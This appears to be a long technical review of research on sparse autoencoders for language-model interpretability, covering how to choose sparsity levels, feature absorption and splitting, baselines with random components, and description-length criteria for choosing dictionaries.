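| Nothing | 0.50 |
| 0.5 on every input | 0.25 |
| 0.2 on every input, plus 0.6 when the latent for f₁ is active | 0.16 |

The last option has the lowest error. It changes the latent's decoder direction from f₁ to f₁ + 0.6f₀, which has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with f₁. The coefficient 0.6 is the difference between 80% and 20%. It would be −0.6 if the two percentages were swapped and zero if the features were independent. With an L0 of 1, f₀ could have its own latent, and mixing would gain nothing.

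Negative correlations are very common in language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could pick up a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter because the two rarely occur together.

They repeated the experiment with 50 features, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE trained at that L0 recovered the features. The one trained at 18 still learned many correct latents, but in the one trained at 5 every latent mixed features. The SAE trained at 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary when it was also limited to 5 active latents. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary.

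Part of that gap may come from a constant offset, which the trained SAE could learn but the correct dictionary in this comparison didn't have. In the two-feature case, an offset alone halves the error. But an offset can't explain why the SAE that started at the correct solution went on to mix its latents.

### Looking for the right L0

If L0 has a correct value, an analyst needs a way to find it without knowing the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reason that because most features are absent from any given input, most decoder directions in a correct dictionary should overlap little with an arbitrary input, while directions that mix features should overlap more. They compute the overlap of every decoder direction with every input in a batch of b inputs, sort the results from highest to lowest, and take the value at position n·b, where n is well above any plausible L0. In the 50-feature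 experiment, this score was lowest at the true L0 of 11, for both n = 12 and n = 18. The average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions was also lowest there.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both, the score rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a labeled concept from a few latents, also worked best at around 200. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimated the right L0 to be 200–250, but most of the public SAEs they examined have an L0 below 100.

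The agreement with probing is evidence for the score, since the score doesn't use the probing labels. But the score is less reliable at high L0. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it was nearly flat above an L0 of 200, and its minimum was somewhere in that range. On another layer, the score had a clear minimum for only one choice of n when applied to JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become more specific while others became more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit every latent.

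The method might also work less well outside the toy experiments. Their true features are perpendicular, so the correct dictionary necessarily has the least overlap between its directions. Features in superposition overlap, but the axes from principal component analysis would get a perfect score on pairwise cosine despite missing most of those features.

### How many true features do SAEs recover?

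A dictionary can also fail in ways other than mixing correlated features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with the features active independently and about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20).

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When frequencies varied widely, which is more realistic, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three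 recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These SAEs explain 0.71 of the variance, whereas the correct dictionary could explain all of it using the true codes, which have about 20 active entries. By the spark theorem, exact codes of that size are unique here, but the SAEs' reconstructions are too inexact for the theorem to help.

The encoder is one likely obstacle. With 20 features active, the readout of an inactive feature is noise with a standard deviation of about half a typical feature's strength. Dozens of the roughly 3,180 inactive features will have higher readouts than a typical active one, so a one-step encoder would pick many wrong latents even if it had the correct directions. The experiment shows that a mostly wrong dictionary can explain 71% of the variance. Unlike the experiments with a low L0, it doesn't show that a wrong dictionary fits better than the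 right one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a larger test on artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*, with more than 16,000 features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. They consider it a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails when the data really are sums of feature directions is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four types of SAE on it. In the table, recovery is the highest cosine similarity between a true feature and any decoder direction, averaged over the true features.

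| SAE | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

At k = 20, explained variance ranks the four SAEs in the same order as recovery does. At k = 100, the two rankings differ only in the order of two SAEs that are nearly tied on both measures. Reconstruction at equal sparsity was therefore a decent guide to which SAE was better here, though a poor one to how good any of them was. It was unreliable for comparing SAEs at different sparsity levels. BatchTopK at k = 100 and TopK at k = 20 explain almost the same variance, but their recovery scores are 0.489 and 0.644.

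*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited training compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged even though decoder directions from different seeds are hardly more similar than those of random dictionaries.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues asked a different question: how well does an SAE score if part of it can't learn? They trained three handicapped versions alongside ordinary SAEs:

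- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that detect each latent stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training text. Besides explained variance, the comparison included three tests that researchers use as evidence that latents are meaningful. For interpretability, one language model wrote a description of each latent and another used it to predict which texts activate the latent, where a score of 0.5 is chance. For probing, a classifier used the best one or five latents to identify concepts such as a person's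 profession or the language of a text.

The causal editing test changes one fact and checks whether others stay the same. For example, experimenters replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the rest.

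| BatchTopK SAE, L0 = 160 | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarize the results as the baselines matching trained SAEs, with scores of 0.79 against 0.85 on reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does badly on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on causal editing but does worse on probing.

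*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded in its February 2026 abstract that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised version claims more narrowly that the usual metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The data support this claim much better.

### What trained SAEs do better

Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen version, with three seeds each, across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30. It was significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Trained SAEs also beat the best baseline at five-latent probing, by 3–8%.

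Some of the ties are due more to the test than to the SAEs. An edit that changes nothing preserves every other fact, so it should score about 0.5 on causal editing. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and found two of its metrics unfit for use. The others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

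It also matters which part of the SAE a test examines. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and both frozen-decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for these two tests, and it does noticeably worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, and its one-latent probing accuracy was 0.638. It still beat chance, perhaps because some of 73,728 latents will match a concept by luck. (Interpretability scores are a weak test in another way too, since SAEs trained on language models with random weights often get similar ones, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.)

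The soft-frozen decoder is the most competitive baseline, but it is doubtful that it counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it does, because the chance that any of the random starting directions has a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. That calculation rules out a close match to an arbitrary feature but not a partial one. The decoder can still learn a good deal, because a direction can turn by 37 degrees and keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting position. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature, and turning it 37 degrees toward that feature raises the cosine to about 0.6.

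A stricter limit partly addresses this objection. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a direction can turn by only 18 degrees, which gives it a cosine of about 0.33 with its target. Explained variance then fell to 0.691, but the score for one-latent probing was still 0.637 and the score for causal editing was 0.681. So the probing and editing scores depend fairly little on how well the decoder directions match anything, even if the directions aren't strictly random.

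### Guarantees of recovery

Other researchers have asked when an SAE must find the right features. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few features with nonnegative weights, and add four conditions:

- The number of features active on one input stays below a fixed limit, however many features there are.
- A feature has a substantial average strength when it is active.
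- Any two feature directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Of the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

They prove that, under these conditions, the data determine a smallest dictionary, up to a small error. Any other dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly and meets the conditions either agrees with it or splits its features into finer ones. Unlike Hillar and Sommer's theorem, this theorem doesn't require the analyst to know the number of features.

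The condition on co-occurrence is the least plausible one for language. With 10,000 features, the limit of 1/√n is 1%, but a feature for North American countries would almost always occur with one for countries in general. Correlations like those in the low-L0 experiments also break the condition. In simulations with 256 features, Chen and colleagues found that recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n.

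They also prove that a training method finds the features. The method adjusts each latent's offset until the latent is active at a chosen frequency p. The proof covers a simplified version with fixed offsets, random feature directions and features of similar frequency, and it requires a very large SAE. If s features of equal strength are active on each input, the required number of latents is roughly n(1/p)ˢ. For 384 features with s = 3 and p = 0.01, that is about 384 million. In their simulations, at most three latents per feature were enough. They attribute the difference to interactions between latents that the proof ignores.

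The proof removes these interactions by making the SAE's output vanishingly small. Each latent then moves toward the inputs that activate it, regardless of what the other latents have already reconstructed. The guarantee therefore applies to the result of this training method, and doesn't imply that an SAE with low reconstruction error has found the right features.

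## Sparsity and the latent for Einstein

The case for sparsity is that if each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, the accurate code with the fewest active latents should use those directions.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate this with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk from a window every day and must describe the view in very few words. A single word, "sidewalktree", would shorten most descriptions, but a tree on its own would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", a tree on its own needs only one word, and the vocabulary is no larger.

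When features are independent, SAEs behave as the argument predicts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from four perpendicular features, one active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. An SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four.

### Blue squares

The argument about the tree depends on trees sometimes appearing without sidewalks, but a color always comes with a shape. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes, and compare two dictionaries that both reconstruct every colored shape exactly. The table covers the case where the six color and shape directions are perpendicular and each have strength 1.

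| Dictionary | Latents | Active latents per input | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per color and one per shape | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent per combination, such as "blue square" | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

The dictionary of combinations is sparser whether we count active latents or add up their weights. Unlike description length, neither measure counts the extra bits needed to pick a latent from a longer list. But the dictionary of combinations needs nine latents, so an SAE with room for only six can't use it. The parts that an SAE finds therefore depend on its size. The difference in dictionary size grows quickly with more attributes. Four attributes with ten values each need 40 latents if coded separately and 10,000 if every combination has its own.

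The essay *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* similarly argues that the L1 penalty can favor latents for common combinations of features over latents for the features themselves. The penalty doesn't depend on how the network uses color and shape. Latents for combinations of the two give the sparser code even if one later layer uses only the color and another only the shape.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

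Leask and colleagues studied the effect of size in eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with twice as many latents as the one before. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the error, the latent is novel, meaning it carries information the smaller SAE was missing. If adding it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now included twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent, and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding it alongside them.

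Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so comparing decoder directions serves as a shortcut. A latent in the larger SAE counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. In the 1,536-latent SAE, 657 latents are novel relative to the 768-latent one. One of them responds to "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

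Differences between training runs probably don't explain most of this. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart, compared with 57% here, so the smaller SAE is incomplete.

Swapping in reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0, because the larger SAE codes the same information more sparsely. Leask and colleagues report that the swaps lower the error on average, but also that they generally raise it. Both can be true only if a few swaps lower the error a lot.

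The threshold is a matter of judgment, and they lowered it to 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. It can also misclassify combinations. In the example above, the latent for blue squares has a similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", just enough to link it to them. A latent for large blue squares would have a similarity of only 0.58 with each of its three parts, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three.

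Decoder directions can also be misleading about when latents are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly, two latents can have the same decoder direction but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but identical activity. In the GPT-2 SAEs, though, decoder similarity and activity similarity mostly agreed for pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5.

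### The parts of "Einstein"

Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE, as a latent for blue squares would be close to one for blue and one for squares. To take such latents apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of an arbitrary direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the original SAE's latents share a lot of structure.

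| Latent | Its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports, sports leagues, activities and actions, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android (the operating system) | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE, and retraining the encoder, made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. So the latent for Einstein is roughly a sum of latents that a smaller SAE would have learned.

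To test whether the decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they fit best. It chose correctly in 73% of 1,000 trials, compared with 20% for guessing. This isn't a very demanding test. The four wrong options were random latents, so matching the general topic would often be enough. Each meta-latent's description also came from the latents that use it, which may have included the correct answer.

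These results are good evidence that many latents aren't atomic, but the meta-latents may not be atomic either. The meta-SAE is also trained to find an accurate code with few active entries, and Leask and colleagues chose its size and sparsity. With more meta-latents, the same objective could favor a single meta-latent for famous German scientists, just as it favors a latent for blue squares.

The decomposition also leaves out 45% of the variance on average. Max Planck was a famous German scientist too, so some of what distinguishes Einstein may be in the remainder. Leask and colleagues say their methods don't identify canonical units, and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

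### Feature splitting and absorption

In one case of feature splitting, Bricken and colleagues found that a larger SAE replaced a latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) with separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with uppercase and lowercase L. They don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because an analyst can still recognize the pieces.

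Feature absorption is harder to notice. The broad latent survives, but stops firing on some inputs because a narrower latent fires instead. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires on that word, and its decoder direction has a small component along the "starts with S" direction. But this latent fires about five times as strongly as the S latent usually does, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

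Setting the "short" latent to zero made the model much less likely to identify the first letter correctly. But when the team first removed the S component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. The model was therefore using that S component, even though the latent that seemed to represent S was inactive. The team found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones.

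They then produced absorption in the four-feature experiment with one change, making the second feature appear only on inputs that had the first. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of both features. The reconstruction was still exact. Compared with using separate latents for the two features, absorption lowers the average number of active latents per input from 0.30 to 0.25 and the average sum of weights from 0.30 to 0.27.

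### Why the objective forces them

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that every latent in an optimal dictionary must meet. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty, decoder directions of length 1 and an ideal encoder that always finds the best code. For a latent d,

−cos θ_d ∈ convex hull of { z̄ / |min z̄| : z_d = 0 }

Here cos θ_d lists the cosine similarities between latent d's direction and every other latent's. The vector z̄ holds the latents' values on one input, minus each latent's average. The division scales each latent by the size of its lowest value after this subtraction. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of these scaled vectors over inputs where latent d is off.

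The condition is simpler for two latents. The negative of their cosine similarity must lie within the range of scaled values that one latent takes while the other is off. Suppose a "Labrador" latent is active at strength 1 on 5% of inputs, so its scaled value is −1 when it is off and 19 when it is on. If it were active independently of a "dog" latent, its scaled values while the "dog" latent is off would range from −1 to 19, and any angle between the two directions would be allowed.

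But Labradors are dogs, so "Labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, and the only value in the range is −1. The condition then requires a cosine similarity of exactly 1, so the two directions would have to be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a latent that is active only when another is, unless both have the same direction.

A small change to the code shows why. Let c be the cosine similarity between the two directions. Suppose we lower "dog" by a small amount ε whenever "Labrador" is active, and add ε times the dog direction to the Labrador direction to compensate. The reconstruction stays the same, but the weight on "dog" falls by ε. The Labrador direction is now slightly longer, and rescaling it to length 1 raises the weight on "Labrador" by only about εc. So the penalty falls unless c is 1. This change is possible only because "dog" is active on every input with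 a Labrador, since a latent at zero can't go any lower.

If this continues until the "dog" latent is zero on Labradors, the result is absorption, and "dog" then means "dog of any other breed". Splitting gives every breed its own latent and removes "dog". Both produce a set of latents that are never active together, which can meet the condition.

Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 SAE and found no violations of the optimality condition on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and in most of them one latent was active only when another was. So the absence of such pairs on an SAE's training data is weak evidence about whether the network represents hierarchies. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and real encoders may not reach the optimum.

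Splitting continues as the dictionary grows. Suppose a data point activates two latents that point in different directions. A single latent in the direction of the data point can reconstruct it equally well with less total weight. With unlimited width, one optimal dictionary therefore gives every data point its own latent, which is the useless list that Sharkey and colleagues warned about.

Fewer latents are enough if many points lie on the same ray from the SAE's constant offset, because those points can share a latent. Points within a distance λ of the offset don't need a latent. In a two-dimensional dataset shaped like a cross, a dictionary with room for 30 latents used only four. The nine colored shapes lie on nine rays, so splitting would stop at nine latents. Activations from real text are much more varied, and an SAE with 98,304 latents trained on 300 million tokens is still far from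 the point where splitting would stop.

### Changing the objective

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs to prevent absorption. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from the first m latents for several values of m:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

With 65,536 latents in total, the nested dictionaries contained the first m latents, for m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose "dog" is among the first 2,048 latents and "Labrador" comes later. If "dog" stops firing on Labradors, the smallest dictionary reconstructs those inputs worse, so the training loss penalizes this absorption.

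On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 latents active, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. In a separate comparison, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of a Matryoshka SAE and 55% for a BatchTopK SAE, so the Matryoshka latents shared less structure.

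The method assumes that broad features belong in small dictionaries and that the chosen sizes separate them from narrower ones. If "dog" and "Labrador" fall into the same group, the method does not penalize absorption. The amount of absorption also depends on how the loss weights each dictionary. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries less weight, reconstruction improved but absorption got worse.

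The small dictionaries also have fewer latents than there are features, so they can mix correlated features, much as SAEs do when L0 is too low. This may be one reason the Matryoshka SAE has poor recovery scores on *SynthSAEBench*, even though that benchmark includes feature hierarchies.

Wang and colleagues take nesting further with ordered SAEs, in which every latent forms its own group and the loss covers dictionaries of every length. They assume the features have a natural order, from most to least frequent. This suits hierarchies, because a parent is at least as common as any of its children. On artificial data with 100 directions in 80 dimensions, the mean similarity between learned and true directions was 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, the early latents were more reproducible than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but average reproducibility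 across all latents was lower.

Wang and colleagues also give a theorem that this loss recovers the true dictionary in the right order if the data are exactly sparse and the dictionary's spark is large enough. That is hard to reconcile with the tendency to mix features. If perpendicular features sometimes occur together, turning the first latent slightly toward another feature lowers the error of the one-latent dictionary in proportion to the turn, but raises the error of the full dictionary only with the square of the turn. A small enough turn therefore lowers the total loss, so the true dictionary shouldn't be the minimum.

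Orthogonal SAEs penalize similar decoder directions instead of using nesting. During training, *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) finds each direction's highest cosine similarity with another in a random block of 8,192 latents and penalizes its square. This discourages absorption because a latent for "dog plus Labrador" points partly along the "dog" direction, and the penalty applies to that overlap. With 70 latents active on Gemma-2-2B, absorption fell by 65% and the measured rate of composite latents fell by 15%, while explained variance was slightly lower.

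This penalty assumes that the true features are close to perpendicular. That is doubtful for related concepts, since a network might use similar directions for a Labrador and a poodle. The penalty would push those directions apart even if they are close in the network. The analyst also has to choose the penalty's weight, which is 0.25 here. Lower similarity between these SAEs' decoder directions is expected, because training minimizes it directly. The same caution applies to *C²R* (2026), a newer method that scores slightly better than orthogonal SAEs when composition is measured by decoder similarity.

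### Keeping sparsity but setting it correctly

Peng and colleagues defend sparsity itself. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features, that different sums of up to K features never nearly cancel, and that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary meeting the same no-cancellation requirement can reconstruct all the data with fewer than K active latents. Any such dictionary with fewer latents in total than there are features must sometimes use at least 2K at once.

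The colored shapes don't meet these conditions. No object has two colors, and each color has only one strength, so the dictionary of nine combinations needs one active latent instead of two.

A further result is that, with suitable sparsity and data, a dictionary too small to hold every feature should recover the most common ones first, and a large enough dictionary should contain both parent and child features. A broad latent that splits as the dictionary grows should therefore reappear when the dictionary grows further.

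Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn text into vectors that represent its meaning. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger size. In hierarchies of places, species and word prefixes, the two largest sizes recovered features best at every level, though some parent features disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones. Even if all of the roughly 4,000 latents had persisted, they would make up only about 3% of the largest SAE, so their persistence is little evidence about whether most of its latents are atomic.

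These results seem to contradict Dorrell's because the objectives are different. An L1 penalty falls with any reduction in total weight, so merging a parent into its child always lowers it. Peng and colleagues instead allow up to K active latents, with no benefit from using fewer, so merging the true features doesn't help if K is large enough for all of them.

BatchTopK SAEs also limit the number of active latents, but they had an absorption rate of 0.49 with 40 latents active. That limit may have been too low, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that the same layer of Gemma-2-2B needs about 200 active latents. But Chanin and colleagues found that varying the sparsity of SAEs didn't eliminate absorption, so a low limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

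## Description length and the dictionary that compresses best

Sparsity penalties charge for each active latent but not for the length of the list it comes from, which is one reason a dictionary of combinations can look cheaper than a dictionary of parts. The minimum description length principle charges for both. In the standard form given in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), the best model M for data D is the one that minimizes

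L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data to someone who already has the model. Both terms are in bits, so the analyst can add them without choosing a λ to weight one against the other. If minimizing this sum worked for dictionaries, the analyst could use it to choose the number of latents and the L0 together.

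### An SAE as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed treating an SAE as a way to send activation vectors to another person. The sender transmits the decoder once. For each activation vector, the sender then transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver rebuilds the vector from that. Among SAEs whose error is below a chosen tolerance, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits. A simple upper bound on the bits per vector is

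DL ≲ L0 · (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits for each latent value, D is now the number of latents, and log₂ D is the cost of naming one of them. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent. For an SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, doubling is worthwhile only if it lowers L0 to about 62.

Compression alone would allow codes that nobody could read, so Ayonrinde and colleagues added a requirement they call independent additivity. The explanation of a whole code must be roughly the sum of the explanations of its latents:

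e(z) ≈ Σᵢ e(zᵢ)

With 25,000 latents there are about 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to learn how each pair interacts. An ordinary SAE decoder meets the requirement because it only adds directions. The requirement also means that the length of a code is the sum of separate lengths for each latent. The shortest average length for latent i is the entropy of its values, H(pᵢ) = −Σ pᵢ(z) log₂ pᵢ(z), so a latent that is nearly always off adds very little to the average code length.

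### Bits per token in GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three codes for GPT-2 activations, all with 7 bits per value, to show that SAEs compress them. The first was a public SAE. The second sent the 768 numbers in each activation vector directly. The third had one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so each text activated only one latent.

| Code | L0 | Dictionary size | Published bits per token | Bits by the formula |
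|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Dense activations | 768 | none | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One latent per text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The third published figure is wrong. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so specifying one 128-token text takes 128 · log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits. The formula adds 7 bits for the latent's value, but the published figure is 1,999 multiplied by 7. With the correction, the sparsest code is much shorter than the dense one, though the SAE's is still shorter than both.

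The SAE's lead over the dense code is also smaller than it looks, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair. A standard result in information theory implies that an ideal dense code with the same 7% error needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.9 bits per number, or about 1,470 bits in total. The SAE's code can be shortened too, by about 300 bits to roughly 1,100, because the order of the active latents doesn't matter and they can be named as an unordered set. Better codes could shorten both further, so it's unclear from these figures how much the SAE saves.

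A bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, because it is sent only once. That is reasonable for the SAE, whose 25,000 directions take about 134 million bits, or less than half a bit per token over 300 million tokens. But a dictionary could instead have one latent for each vector that occurs in those tokens. Naming a latent would then take only 28 bits, so with the dictionary left out, this code would be about 40 times shorter than the SAE's. Counting the dictionary is what excludes such a list of the data, since each direction takes 5,376 bits to send and the receiver would use most of them only once.

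### Strokes of handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs of many sizes directly on the images and kept those with a mean squared error of about 0.015. They then rounded the latent values to about 5 bits each, the coarsest rounding that didn't noticeably raise the error, and added up the entropies of the latents.

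SAEs with few latents and a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while SAEs with many latents and a low L0 learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

This result is appealing because nothing in the SAE's training specified strokes. But the only evidence that strokes are the right parts is that they look right, and the images have no known list of true parts for comparison. The calculation also counted only the latent values and left out the dictionary itself. Each latent's dictionary entry has 784 numbers, one per pixel. At 5 bits per number, spread over MNIST's 60,000 training images, every thousand latents would add about 65 bits per image. Including these bits could move the optimum toward smaller dictionaries.

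### Splitting and absorption in bits

Choosing a dictionary by description length can lead to a different decision about feature splitting than choosing by sparsity. Suppose A and B are on-or-off features, each present on 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, while another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. Both reconstruct the data exactly.

| Inputs with both A and B | Two latents: L0 | Two latents: bits | Three latents: L0 | Three latents: bits |
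|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.15 | 0.859 |

L0 always favors the three latents, while description length favors them only when A and B occur together often enough, here on more than about 2.5% of inputs. This is an improvement because it stops the dictionary from filling up with accidental combinations. But description length, like sparsity, doesn't measure how the network uses A and B.

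Absorption is harder to avoid. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. A latent for all animals and another for birds take 0.755 bits per input to encode. If the "animal" latent stops firing on birds, the total falls to 0.573 bits. So with an ordinary decoder, description length favors absorption just as sparsity does.

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in a tree, so that the sender transmits the "bird" latent only when "animal" is active. The description length is then H(0.1) + 0.1 · H(0.5) = 0.569 bits. The tree code is never longer than the absorbed code, and it keeps a single latent that covers all animals. In this example, though, it is shorter by only 0.004 bits, and only because the analyst changed the kind of code.

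### Choosing between two codes for one activation

Description length could also break ties that L0 leaves. The point (2, 1) earlier had two exact codes with two active latents each, and the same thing happens whenever a dictionary contains three directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − αf₁. Then

f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃

Both sides have two active latents and give the same reconstruction, but an analyst who explains an activation by listing its latents would get two different explanations. As before, the sum of weights could break the tie only as an extra preference, and another encoder for the same decoder might produce the other code.

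In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 16 of a Gemma 2 model, latents 2861, 12998 and 16146 roughly fit the pattern with α = 0.01. According to their automated descriptions, the first pair is entirely about symbols, while the second pair includes expressions of inability.

The example is weaker than the algebra because, with α at 0.01, the relation implies that f₂ and f₃ point in almost the same direction. The example mainly shows that two latents with nearly identical decoder directions have very different descriptions, which can happen if their encoders respond to different inputs.

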